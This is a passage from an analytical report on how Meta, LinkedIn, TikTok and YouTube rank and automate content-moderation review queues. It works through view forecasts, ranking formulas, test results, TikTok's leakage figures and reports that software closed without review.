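The other half of the formula needs a forecast of future views. Meta uses a Hawkes process, a model of events that trigger more events of the same kind. Each view raises the rate of further views for a while, because some viewers share the post, and then the effect fades. Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2020), in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, show that if the effect fades exponentially, the expected number of views in the next t hours is

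(λ ÷ α) × (1 − e^(−αt))

where λ is the current number of views per hour and α measures how quickly the post is running out of momentum. As t grows, the second bracket approaches 1, so λ ÷ α is the total still to come.

Suppose two posts are each getting 1,000 views an hour. If the first has an α of 0.1, it is expected to get 10,000 more views, about 6,300 of them in the next ten hours. The second, with an α of 0.02, is expected to get five times as many, or 50,000, with about 9,100 in the next ten hours.

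The estimate of α therefore matters a lot. In the model, α equals the speed at which the effect of a view fades, multiplied by one minus the average number of further views each view triggers. If the effect fades at a rate of 1 per hour, α is 0.1 when each view triggers an average of 0.9 further views, and 0.02 when it triggers 0.98. That increase of less than a tenth in further views per view makes the post's future audience five times as large.

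Meta uses two sets of decision trees, one to predict a post's views over a fixed period such as a day and one to predict α. The formula then extends the prediction to any other period. The trees use 1,889 features of the post, the page that published it and users' reactions so far. Fitting this model to each post separately would take too long for posts with millions of views. With the trees, the computing time is the same for a post with ten views as for one with ten million.

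The forecasts are much better at ordering posts than at predicting their exact audience. Haimovich and colleagues tested them on 100,000 posts by public pages from October 2020. Half of the forecasts of final views were off by more than 56.5%, so for a post that got 10,000 views, the forecast had an even chance of being below 4,350 or above 15,650. The rank correlation was 0.821. If this is Kendall's tau, as the symbol in the paper suggests, the model put about 91% of pairs of posts in the right order. A version of SEISMIC, an earlier Hawkes model, had a median error of 69.8% and a rank correlation of 0.769. For posts with fewer than 1,000 views, the correlation for Meta's model fell to 0.713.

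A queue mostly needs the forecast to rank posts correctly by views, but integrity value multiplies that forecast by severity, so the size of the errors matters too. Overestimating a post's views by 50% can place it above another post that is 40% more severe.

The test also left out posts that broke the rules, which matter most. Moderators had reviewed all 100,000 posts in the test and found no violations. This choice was practical, because removing a violating post cuts its spread short and nobody can observe how many views it would have received. But posts written to provoke may spread differently from a company's announcements, and posts may spread differently in private groups than on public pages.

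### Ranking by how fast value is being lost

A post that nobody reviews now can still be reviewed in an hour, so the ranker has to consider how much harm the post could do in the meantime. A post that will get 50,000 more views by midnight needs review sooner than one that will get the same number over a month. Avadhanula and colleagues therefore adapt the cµ (c-mu) rule from queueing theory, so that moderators first review the post whose integrity value is changing fastest, rather than the one with the highest integrity value.

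Facebook's queues do not meet the conditions under which this rule is optimal. Makhijani and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the ranker, mention a practical difficulty as well. Views arrive one by one, so measuring their rate requires choosing a period, and the theory does not specify its length. A five-minute period would pick up a surge quickly but also react to noise, while a full day would give steadier figures too late.

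It is unclear what happens to the constant. Future views shrink as people see a post, but a constant doesn't change, so it drops out of any rate of change. Integrity value then falls at a speed of views per hour times severity, whatever the constant is. Meta may instead have added a constant to the hourly rate, which would treat every severe post as doing some harm each hour even if nobody new sees it. The choice makes a large difference to the three invented posts:

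| Post | Expected severity | Views per hour | Rate of loss, no constant | Rate of loss, 200 views per hour added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,400 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 600 | 12,600 |
| C | 0.1 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 4,020 |

B ranks last without the constant and first with it. Avadhanula and colleagues do not say which version Meta uses. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same problem that two of them worked on, gives Meta's rule as the probability of violation times the views in the last period, with no constant. If this is right, the constant affects how Meta measures success but not which post a reviewer sees next, and a threat that only its target reads gets hardly any priority. But this version of the rule may be simplified, since it also leaves out severity.

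The same study shows why the cµ rule can go wrong even when its inputs are correct. In its example, one text post and one video arrive in every period, and moderators have time to review only one post per period. An unreviewed text post costs 2 in each of five periods. An unreviewed video costs 3 in its first period. It then has a 50% chance of going viral and costing 6 in each of the next four periods; otherwise, it costs nothing more. The cµ rule always picks the new video, because 3 is more than 2. Ranking by expected remaining cost also picks the video, because a video costs 15 on average and a text post costs 10. Under either ranking, every text post goes unreviewed, at a cost of 10 per period.

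Waiting one period to see which videos go viral is better. Each video then costs 3, but half of the videos never need a review, so moderators have time to review half of the texts. The average cost per period falls to 8, with 3 from videos and 5 from texts.

Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a formula that a platform could use. It multiplies the probability of violation by the sum of the latest views and a forecast of future views, and caps the forecast so that a small chance of going extremely viral does not dominate the ranking. They simulated the formula on the view histories of 14,041 YouTube videos. Violating content received at least 3.6% fewer views than under either older rule, or the same number with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. However, the probabilities of violation were random numbers unrelated to the videos, and the simulation left out severity. Real savings could be smaller,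 particularly if posts that break the rules spread differently from other posts.

### The test of August 2021

Meta compared the bandit ranker with WPIE from 9 to 20 August 2021 in at least 18 markets, including Indonesian, German, Hindi and North America. Reviewers completed 1,184,526 jobs ranked by WPIE and 963,908 ranked by the bandit. With reviewer capacity fixed, the bandit achieved 13% more integrity value than WPIE (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%).

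The bandit was therefore probably better, but the test shows little about how much better, since gains of 2% and 24% would both fit the data. Such a wide range is not surprising for a measure based on views, because a few viral posts on one side of the test can move the total. One post with 10 million views counts as much as 10,000 equally severe posts with 1,000 views each.

The bandit's side had 19% fewer jobs, perhaps because Meta gave it fewer reviewers or because the bandit chose posts that took longer to review. If the 13% is a difference in totals, each job on the bandit's side was worth about 39% more on average. If it is a difference in averages per job, the bandit's total was lower than WPIE's. Avadhanula and colleagues do not explain how they adjusted for the difference in jobs or how they kept the two sides apart, which was one of the difficulties that led Facebook to build QUEST.

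Meta dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through because of "world events". The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, and Dari and Pashto are the main languages of Afghanistan. Leaving these markets out makes the comparison cleaner, but the bandit was built to handle sudden changes in what people post. The published result therefore shows how it did in comparatively ordinary weeks.

The engineers also estimate that WPIE would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the bandit. At 1,800 hours per person, that is about 430 full-time reviewers, or 3% of the 15,000 Meta reported. That seems too few for a 13% gain across the whole workforce. A ranked queue puts the most valuable posts first, so extra hours go to less valuable ones, and 13% more value should take at least 13% more hours. The estimate makes sense if it covers only part of the reviewing, at most about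 6 million hours a year, or a little over a fifth of what 15,000 people would work.

### What integrity value leaves out

The test's score combined reviewers' judgments of severity with Meta's own predictions of views, because the views that a removal prevented could not be counted. A ranker that favours posts with high predicted views will tend to select posts whose predictions are too high, which inflates the total. Both sides of the test probably shared this bias to some extent, so the percentage gain is more trustworthy than the absolute amounts would be. A comparison of prevalence in random samples would have been better evidence, but Avadhanula and colleagues report none.

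Wrongful removals do not lower integrity value and can raise it, because the ranker counts every reviewer decision as correct. If a reviewer correctly leaves up a news video that will get a million more views, the review adds nothing. If she mistakenly removes it as a violation of severity 10, the review adds 10 million points. It also raises the coefficient of whichever model flagged the video, so similar videos will move up the queue. Mistakenly clearing posts, as reviewers did with the Kenosha event, would lower the coefficient and move similar posts down.

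Meta scores the whole system by adding up the integrity value of the posts it sends to reviewers, so posts that nobody reviews don't count. If the amount of hate speech on Facebook doubled, reviewers would find more of it near the top of the queue, and the total would rise even though users were seeing more hate speech. The measure can compare two rankers on the same posts in the same weeks, as in the August test, but it can't show whether a platform is getting safer.

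Independent evidence shows that much hate speech can lie below the point where reviewers stop. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) ranked tweets in several languages by classifier score and found about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2%. This strongly supports ranking, since a reviewer working through those top tweets would find hate speech about 16 times as often as one who picks tweets at random. But the other half was scattered through the remaining 96.8%, where hateful tweets were roughly one-thirtieth as common as in the top group. The study concludes that platforms' reported staffing is too low for high rates of moderation, although AI-guided review could prevent most of users' engagement with hate speech and cost less than the largest possible fines.

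### Later work on calibration

A score can be right on average but wrong for particular groups of posts. Meta's researchers have worked on this problem since 2022, and the bandit's coefficients may share it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 posts a score of 0.6 and 600 of them break the rules, so the score is correct on average. If 900 of the posts are in English and 585 of those break the rules, the rate is 65% for the English posts and 15% for the 100 posts in the other language.

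Each language has its own queues, so model errors change the order within a queue only if they differ between models. If the hate speech model scores Burmese posts too high and the nudity model doesn't, Burmese reviewers will spend too much time on harmless arguments. Avadhanula and colleagues describe one coefficient for each model and bin and do not mention separate ones for each language.

Scores are multicalibrated when they are correct within many overlapping groups at once. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how far a model falls short of this, and note that real predictions seldom achieve it. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) present a method for correcting the scores. It trains decision trees on each case's features and the original model's score to find combinations where the score is too high or too low.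 Each correction can create new errors elsewhere, so the method repeats until results on separate test data stop improving. Engineers don't have to list the groups in advance, which is often hard.

Meta tested MCGrad live on 27 models as a replacement for Platt scaling, a common method that adjusts all scores with a single curve. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, it reduced calibration error for 86% of them, and the median change was a 54% reduction.

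MCGrad did not degrade the original model on the public datasets in the paper, but it did degrade some models at Meta. Calibration error rose by at least 7.6% in the worst tenth of cases, and by at least 26% in the worst tenth of a later round with 65 models. Tax and colleagues examined some of these failures and blamed most of them on engineers' mistakes, such as training and testing on different populations. *Beyond average*, an article from the London School of Economics, where one of MCGrad's authors teaches, is therefore wrong to say that the method never degrades the original model (Barlow and Titherington, 2026).

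Better calibration does not always change which posts get reviewed. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as moderators, reports that temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses all of a model's scores together, made every model's probabilities more accurate without changing any predicted labels. It also reports that the choice of posts for human review depends on how well a model ranks its predictions by uncertainty. Temperature scaling would therefore not improve a queue fed by one model. Meta's ranker compares scores from many models, so adjusting each model separately can improve the ranking. A correction that differs between groups can also change the order of posts scored by the same model.

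Tax and colleagues list content moderation among the uses that need calibrated predictions, but they do not say whether the review ranker is one of the hundreds of Meta models that now use MCGrad. They also warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse when the data change after training. The data in a review queue change constantly, so the bandit updates its coefficients every five minutes.

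## Two other designs: model confidence at LinkedIn, view counts at TikTok

Meta's ranking score multiplies predicted views by severity, while LinkedIn and TikTok have described designs that rely much more on a single signal. LinkedIn orders its review queue by how likely each post is to violate its rules. TikTok screens every upload with software, and a video that gets many views can later go to a moderator even if the software found nothing wrong with it.

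### How LinkedIn scores its queue

LinkedIn explained its system in a 2023 engineering post, *Augmenting our content moderation efforts through machine learning and dynamic content prioritization*. Its moderators had previously reviewed items in order of arrival, with hundreds of thousands needing review each week, according to Search Engine Journal's *New AI Framework Powers LinkedIn’s Content Moderation*. Like Meta, LinkedIn found that reviewers spent much of their time on posts that broke no rule while violating posts waited.

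Some violating posts never reach the queue. LinkedIn describes a first layer of software that aims to filter out certain kinds of violating posts within 300 milliseconds of creation.

The queue's scores come from models built with XGBoost, an open-source program for gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns a number to each resulting group. Gradient boosting adds up the numbers from many small trees, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones.

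In an invented example, 30% of queued items break the rules. The model starts every item at 30%, which it stores as log-odds: ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7), or −0.85. The first tree adds 1.5 to the total for posts that link to newly registered websites, because they break the rules more often. The second subtracts 0.4 for posts from long-established accounts, because their running total is now too high. A post with both features ends at 0.25, which converts back to a probability of 56%. If a reviewer had found that this post broke the rules, the remaining error would be 0.44, and training would fit the next tree to reduce errors like it.

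LinkedIn trained its models on a representative sample of past reviewers' decisions and tested them on decisions from a different period, according to passages Social Media Today quotes. The separate period makes the test harder because a scam often circulates in hundreds of near-identical posts. A test on decisions from the same period would partly measure whether the model can recognize copies of posts it was trained on.

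The engineers tried random combinations of settings and kept the model with "the highest recall at extremely high precision". Precision is the share of the model's positive decisions that are right, and recall is the share of all true cases that it finds. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 queued items break the rules and the required precision is 99%. A model that can pick out 400 items at that precision finds 396 violations, a recall of about 13%. Another that can pick out 600 finds 594, a recall of about 20%, so the engineers would keep the second model.

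That is a sensible way to choose a model that will act without human review. It is less suited to choosing one that sorts a queue, because it compares the models only on the items they score with the most confidence. The second model could rank the other 9,400 items worse than the first does and still be chosen.

### What LinkedIn's figures show

LinkedIn reported that the framework decides about 10% of queued items automatically and cuts the average time to catch violating content by about 60%. In a queue of 300,000 items a week, about 30,000 would need no reviewer. Neither article gives separate figures for automatic removals and automatic clearances.

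The company also said that these automatic decisions have higher precision than a typical human reviewer's. This may well be true, but it isn't clear that the comparison is fair. The automatic decisions cover the tenth of the queue that is easiest for the model, and reviewers would probably make fewer mistakes on those items too.

Automation alone could account for a good part of the 60%. If 30% of the queue breaks the rules and every automatic decision is a removal, software catches a third of the violations almost immediately, which cuts the average time to catch a violation by a third without any reordering. Ranking and the shorter queue would then have to cut the wait for the other violations by 40% to reach LinkedIn's figure. If most automatic decisions are clearances, ranking accounts for more of the reduction.

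A more serious weakness is that the average includes only violations that somebody catches. Suppose reviewers who took posts in order of arrival caught 100 violating posts, each after ten hours. With the ranked queue, they catch 90 of them after three hours and never reach the other ten, which the model scored as harmless. The average time to catch a violation falls by 70%, even though ten posts that reviewers would previously have removed now stay up.

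When LinkedIn reviewed items in order of arrival, reviewers labelled harmless-looking and suspicious items alike, so its engineers could easily draw a representative sample of decisions. A ranked queue yields fewer labels from the bottom, where the model's worst misses are. Social Media Today writes that the models constantly update themselves on the latest examples, although it quotes LinkedIn as saying only that they are trained on past decisions. Frequent updates wouldn't help much if the new examples came mainly from the top of the queue. Meta's ranker adds a margin for models with few reviewed posts, but neither article mentions anything similar at LinkedIn.

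The score also doesn't account for severity, so a spam advert at 0.95 goes ahead of a threat at 0.7. LinkedIn said that the time saved lets reviewers concentrate on content that needs them "due to severity and ambiguity", but the ranking it described uses only the probability of a violation. Leaving out severity probably does less harm on a professional network than it would on Facebook. The framework applied only to feed posts and comments when LinkedIn announced it.

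### TikTok's automated first pass

TikTok used to rely on software mainly to flag uploads for its safety team. In July 2021, after trials in other markets, it announced that it was introducing systems in the United States and Canada that could identify and remove violating videos (TikTok, 2021).

Software now checks signals such as images, audio, titles and keywords in each video before it goes up. If it finds nothing, the video becomes available to view. If it finds a possible violation, it either removes the video or passes it to a moderator, depending on its confidence level. TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation* gives nudity and youth safety as examples of areas where violations are clear-cut enough for automatic removal.

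Press accounts of TikTok's quarterly enforcement reports show how much moderation its software now does. The figures in this table are worldwide and come from HapaKenya's *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement* (2025), IT-Online, APP's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026) and allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), in that order.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Attributed to automation | Share | All other removals |
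|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 189 million | 163.9 million | 87% | 25 million |
| October to December 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 87% | 22.7 million |
| January to March 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million | 97% | 6.0 million |
| April to June 2026 | 188.3 million | 183.4 million | 97% | 4.9 million |

Removals not attributed to automation fell by almost three quarters between the end of 2025 and the start of 2026. Better software may explain this, but such a sudden change could also come from a new way of counting. APP writes that automated technology "detected and removed" the videos, whereas allAfrica writes only that it detected the violations. Under allAfrica's wording, moderators could have made some of the decisions.

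A separate TikTok report for the second half of 2025 gives a more direct figure. According to Global Dating Insights, software acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of these decisions. The report covers about 112 million removals, including comments and adverts. TikTok removed more videos than that worldwide in the last quarter alone, so the report must cover only one region, probably the European Union. An error rate of 2.4% on 105 million automatic removals would still mean about 2.5 million mistakes in six months.

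TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with California's attorney general, states that over 96% of the videos that automated technology removed in 2024 were taken down before anybody had watched them. This figure excludes videos that moderators found later, which would account for most of the views.

The share of videos removed before a single view has since fallen, according to Corporate Samachar's (2026) account of the report for late 2025. The account's explanation is that TikTok has become better at finding older violating videos. That would lower the share, but so would a first pass that missed more violations, and the measure can't distinguish between the two.

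### How views bring a video to a moderator

A moderator may see a TikTok video because software classified it with low confidence, a user reported it, it became popular, or its creator appealed its removal. Software also handles clear-cut reports, leaving moderators with the new or complicated ones.

TikTok seems to hold back at least some of the videos its software was unsure about until a moderator reviews them, since it writes in its California filing that a video "will be posted" if the moderator finds no violation. Unpublished videos have no views, so TikTok can't rank them by view count. A delay in reviewing them affects the people who uploaded them but poses no risk to viewers.

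Once a video is public, TikTok says its automated systems "may send videos with a high number of views" to moderators, to limit the reach of harmful material that the first pass missed. Neither the filing nor the public help page gives the number of views. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in *States probed TikTok for years*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, described internal documents that show a stricter arrangement, in which artificial intelligence typically did the first round of review and human moderators did later rounds only if a video had reached a certain number of views.

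A view-count trigger acts late by design. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 views and a harmful video's total doubles every half hour. If a moderator opens the video two hours after it crosses the threshold, it will already have 160,000 views. A forecast like Meta's could have moved it up the queue at 1,000 views, although forecasts are less reliable for posts that few people have seen.

Lowering the threshold would help, but at TikTok's scale it would take a lot of moderators' time. Users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026. If one in a thousand reached the threshold, moderators would have about 464,000 videos to check each day. At a minute per video, that would take nearly 1,000 people working full-time every day, not counting the work of handling reports and appeals. TikTok says it has more than 40,000 safety professionals, but it doesn't say how many of them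 review videos or in which languages.

### The leakage figures

In October 2024, 14 US attorneys general sued TikTok over harm to young users. Kentucky's complaint included redacted quotes from internal company documents, which Kentucky Public Radio found it could read by copying and pasting the text. A state judge then sealed the complaint, but NPR, the Associated Press and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ had obtained the material.

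The documents gave "leakage" rates for six types of content involving children. RTÉ's *Internal TikTok documents reveal moderation failures and concerns* describes leakage as the percentage of rule-breaking content that TikTok does not moderate or remove. A rate of 36% is therefore a share of the rule-breaking content of that type, not of all videos about children.

The news reports give no sample sizes, but the decimals in the published rates show how small the samples could be. If TikTok missed nine of 23 videos, for example, the rate would be 39.13%, the published figure for physical abuse of minors. This table gives the smallest sample that would produce each rate.

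| Type of content, in TikTok's terms | Leakage | Smallest matching sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fetishizing minors | 100% | 1 of 1 |
| Glorification of minor sexual assault | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| Minor physical abuse | 39.13% | 9 of 23 |
| Normalization of pedophilia | 35.71% | 5 of 14 |
| Minor sexual solicitation | 33.33% | 1 of 3 |
| Leading minors off platform | 30.36% | 17 of 56 |

Larger samples could give the same rates, such as 18 of 46 for physical abuse. But TikTok probably still worked from small samples, at most a few dozen videos for some types. Only about one in ten two-decimal percentages matches any fraction with a denominator of 56 or less, and all six of these rates do. If TikTok missed five of 14 videos that normalised paedophilia, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 16% and 61%. The 100% could be based on a handful of videos, or even one.

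So the rates are good evidence that TikTok missed a substantial share of some very serious material, but they are too weak to show exactly how much or to rank the six types. They are also old. RTÉ notes that many of the documents are undated and that some of the dated ones are from as late as May 2022, so the rates may predate much of the automation that TikTok now reports.

TikTok says it finds over 99% of the videos it removes before anyone reports them. Like Facebook's figure for hate speech, this rate leaves out violating content that the platform never removes. If TikTok removes 640 of 1,000 violating videos, 636 of them before a report, it can truthfully publish a rate of 99.4%, although 360 videos are still up. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, an Associated Press report, quotes an internal message calling the moderation metrics "largely misleading"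 because they "do not account for the content that we miss". In its own lawsuit, Massachusetts also contrasts high published removal rates with internal leakage, meaning violating content that moderation misses, according to the law firm Hunton's *Massachusetts AG Unveils Internal TikTok Documents in Lawsuit Alleging Child Addiction Strategies*.

TikTok replied that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". The objection that the documents are outdated has some merit, for the reason RTÉ gives. But the statements that the three news organisations printed included no newer leakage rates, which only TikTok could supply.

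In an internal TikTok study, videos about suicide and self-harm that passed two stages of moderation, called R1 and R2, averaged 75,370 views before TikTok identified and removed them. Allyn and colleagues treat these stages as human review, while RTÉ describes them only as the initial stages. According to the study, "unmoderated or incorrectly moderated videos" were to blame, so probably some had gone unreviewed and reviewers had misjudged others. A lower view threshold would help only with the unreviewed videos.

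TikTok told RTÉ in response that 99% of the content it removes has fewer than 10,000 views at the time. This figure and the self-harm average can both be right, because most of the 99% is removed automatically before anyone views it, while the average covers only videos that automatic removal had missed. A few very popular videos can also raise an average far above the typical view count. At the volume of spring 2026, the remaining 1% would be almost 1.9 million videos a quarter.

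Comments get much less attention. According to an internal presentation quoted in the complaint, human moderators reviewed a "disproportionately low" 0.25% of them, or one in 400. Comments have no public view count of their own, and an adult who wants to contact a child can post one under a video that breaks no rules.

### What each design misses

These four invented posts all break the rules. In the simplified versions of the two designs, one orders its queue by the model's confidence alone, and the other sends a post to a moderator once it passes 10,000 views.

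| Post | Model's likelihood of violation | Views | Confidence-led queue | View-led queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous challenge presented as a science lesson | 0.03 | 400,000 | Near the bottom | Reviewed |
| A threat to a named classmate | 0.70 | 12 | Near the top | Not reviewed |
| A fake investment offer | 0.95 | 60,000 | Near the top | Reviewed |
| A coded invitation for children to move to a private chat | 0.03 | 12 | Near the bottom | Not reviewed |

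The confidence-led queue fails on the science lesson post because the model confidently misclassifies it. More reviewers would help only if there were enough to reach the low-scoring posts. The view-led queue would catch the science lesson, but only after 10,000 people had watched it. This queue fails on the classmate post, even though the model correctly identified a possible threat.

TikTok's actual system would do better than the simplified one here. Its software could send the threat to a moderator before publication, because a score of 0.70 is suspicious but not conclusive. LinkedIn's would do better on the science lesson if its models detected that a post had suddenly attracted many angry replies. The articles don't list the models' inputs, so we don't know whether they can.

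Both signals would still miss the coded invitation, which Meta's combined score would also rank near the bottom. If the two failures were independent, with 10% of severe violations scoring low and 80% drawing small audiences, 8% would escape both signals. In practice the share is probably higher, because someone trying to reach children without attracting notice has reason to write in code and avoid a large audience. Some of the content types in the leakage documents fit this description, particularly solicitation and moving minors to other apps.

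User reports could fill the gap, but only if someone who sees the post recognises it and reports it. TikTok also takes reports from more than 400 specialist organisations through its Community Partner Channel, and their staff may know codes that neither the software nor an ordinary viewer would recognise. Random sampling doesn't depend on such knowledge, but it finds rare posts slowly. If one video in 100,000 contained a coded invitation, a moderator who checked 10,000 random videos would have about a 90% chance of finding none.

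## Reports closed without anyone reading them, from the pandemic to 2026

A user report can alert reviewers to a post that classifiers and view counts both miss, but only if somebody reads the report. Meta's software closes some reports before any reviewer opens them, and the posts stay up. The company introduced one set of rules for closing reports this way at the start of the pandemic, when it sent its reviewers home.

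### What Facebook protected in spring 2020

In March 2020 Facebook warned users that "we will not get to some reports at all", the NZ Herald reported. The company gave its remaining reviewers high-severity posts first. Facebook told reporters in August that full-time employees, who normally train and manage the contract reviewers, had taken on more of the worst cases.

Users also lost most of their chances to object. According to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* (2020), the company had not always been able to offer appeals for the previous seven weeks. In July it announced that users could register their disagreement, but that it "likely won't review content a second time". Appeals fell to near zero in every category, as Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reported. Gizmodo also gave these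 figures for the posts that Facebook acted on:

| Type of content | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | −52% |
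| Graphic violence, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |

Facebook ranked suicide and child exploitation among its highest priorities, yet three of the four figures for them fell. Ranking a suicide video first achieves little if reviewers working from home can't open it.

Rosen (2020) wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that Facebook had still dealt with the most harmful posts about suicide and child exploitation. The removal totals don't show whether this is true, because a live suicide video and a mild, months-old post each count as one removal.

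The pandemic doesn't explain the whole decline. Facebook had acted on 5 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the drop came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at their desks until March. The exact numbers are a little uncertain because Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists a February 2021 correction to Facebook's figures for this category.

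Fewer removals of suicide and self-injury content also do not prove that users saw more of it. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), the data sheet for the second quarter, put such content at less than 0.05% of views. That figure is too coarse to show whether the share rose, because it could have quadrupled from 0.01% to 0.04% and still been below 0.05%.

Most reviewers were back online by August, working from home. But Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) still mentioned reduced review capacity, presumably because many reviewers could not yet handle every type of post.

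### YouTube's choice to remove more

YouTube was short of reviewers too. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options. The company could limit its software to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violating videos up, or it could let the software remove far more videos without review, including some that broke no rule. It chose the second. Removals more than tripled for violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy.

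YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos from April to June, according to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*. It had removed six million in the previous quarter, according to the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*. YouTube wrote that removals had more than doubled, but by these numbers they rose about 90%.

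Uploaders appealed about 325,000 of the removals, twice as many as in the previous quarter, and YouTube reinstated about 50% of the appealed videos, up from 25%. Reinstatements therefore rose about fourfold, from roughly 40,000 to 160,000. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported only a doubling.

Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the success of about half of those appeals doesn't mean that half of all removals were mistakes. Reinstated videos made up 1.4% of removals, which is best read as a minimum for the error rate. Two thirds of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, and people may not bother to appeal the removal of a video that hardly anyone watched.

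YouTube put extra resources into reviewing appeals. It also mostly withheld strikes, which are penalties against an account, when no person had reviewed the video. So although it made more mistakes, it kept a way of finding and correcting some of them, which Facebook had largely given up. Having a way to correct mistakes matters even more for missed violations, because an uploader notices when a video disappears, but a post that wrongly stays up may trouble only its target and the person who reported it.

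### A pandemic rule still in force in 2023

Several Oversight Board decisions describe automatic closing step by step. The Board picks its cases, so its decisions show how automatic closing leaves violations up, but not how often. People who give up after Meta closes their report also never reach the Board. To estimate the frequency, Meta would have to count the reports it closes unread and have people review a random sample of them.

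One case began on 8 September 2020, when an Instagram user with about 10,000 followers posted a cartoon of Squidward from the children's series *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The text beside him questioned whether the Nazis could have murdered six million Jews and whether Auschwitz had crematoria. The post got fewer than 500 views, but users reported it six times as hate speech.

The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) describes what happened to six reports about one post. Four arrived before 12 October 2020, when Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial. Software handled three of them, and a reviewer looked at the post on 7 October and found no violation. After the ban, software closed one more report without review. The last report reached a person, who cleared the post again on 25 May 2023. The user who filed that report appealed, and software closed the appeal.

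The software was applying what Meta called its COVID-19 automation policies. These closed review jobs based on "a variety of criteria", which Meta did not specify further, but kept potentially high-risk reports open. The policies were still closing appeals more than three years after Meta introduced them, and after the World Health Organization had declared the global health emergency over.

The post's tiny audience may explain why software closed the reports, but not why two human reviewers who saw the post left it up. Meta accepts that the 2023 reviewer made a mistake but says the 2020 reviewer correctly applied the rules of the time. The Board disagrees because those rules already banned mocking the victims of hate crimes, and it considers a cartoon that denies the Holocaust to be mockery. Even if Meta is right, a rule change made the 2020 decision out of date five days later.

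Nobody can say why the second reviewer cleared the post, because Meta doesn't require reviewers to record their reasons for leaving something up. An appeal could have corrected the error. Suppose reviewers wrongly clear a certain kind of post 10% of the time. If a second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, an appeal cuts the share that stays up from 10% to 1%. If software closes the appeal without anyone reading it, the share stays at 10%. Even when a person reads the appeal, the reduction is smaller in practice because reviewers work from the same instructions. All four people who reviewed the Kenosha militia's event made the same mistake.

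### Closed after 48 hours

In May 2021 a Facebook user in Iraq posted a photograph of a Syrian activist with bruises on her face and body. The people who beat her are believed to have had links to Bashar al-Assad's government. The Arabic caption joked that her husband had beaten her over a spelling mistake. In the joke, she wrote to ask him for a veil, but he read "donkey", a word that differs by one dot. The caption concluded that she got what she deserved.

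In February 2023, one user reported a post with about 20,000 views three times, and no reviewer opened it. Meta's software closes any report that nobody reviews within 48 hours, according to the Oversight Board's *Image of gender-based violence* (2023). Meta removed the post for bullying and harassment only after the Board had taken up the case.

Meta confirmed to the Board that virality and severity affect the ranking, but did not say how this post scored. Both probably lowered its rank. The post had taken almost two years to get 20,000 views, and a post that old may get few more.

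Suppose, using invented values, that Meta expects the old post to get 100 more views and gives it an expected severity of 3. With a constant of 2,000, Meta's formula gives (100 + 2,000) × 3, or 6,300. A new post with the same expected severity and 20,000 expected views scores 66,000. To match that, the old post would need an expected severity above 31. A threat to kill might reach that level, but a joke about an injury probably would not. The Board raised this possibility, writing that the lack of review "may indicate that this type of violation is not prioritized".

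Software would also have struggled to estimate how likely the post was to break Meta's rules. Neither the photograph nor the caption named the woman, and Meta's regional team later recognised her. Meta had a bullying classifier for Arabic in general, but BSR, a consultancy Meta had hired to review its human rights record, had found problems that may come from poor handling of Arabic dialects. The user had also reported the post for incitement to violence, but it broke a different rule.

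The time limit did less damage than the ranking, at least on an ordinary day. Suppose the reviewers for one language can decide 1,000 reports a day and 1,500 arrive. Without a limit, the backlog grows by 500 a day and reaches 15,000 in a month. With a 48-hour limit, the backlog levels off at about 1,000, and software closes 500 reports a day unread. Reviewers make the same number of decisions either way, and they mostly open the same posts, because the reports that expire are ones they would not have reached anyway.

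The two-day limit matters more when the workload drops. If only 600 jobs arrive one Sunday, reviewers have time for 400 older ones, but a serious post reported on Wednesday has already left the queue. Even a term that raises a job's rank as it waits would have only that long to move it up.

A limit like this also makes turnaround time look better than it should, because every report that a person reads has waited 48 hours or less, no matter how many the software closes unread.

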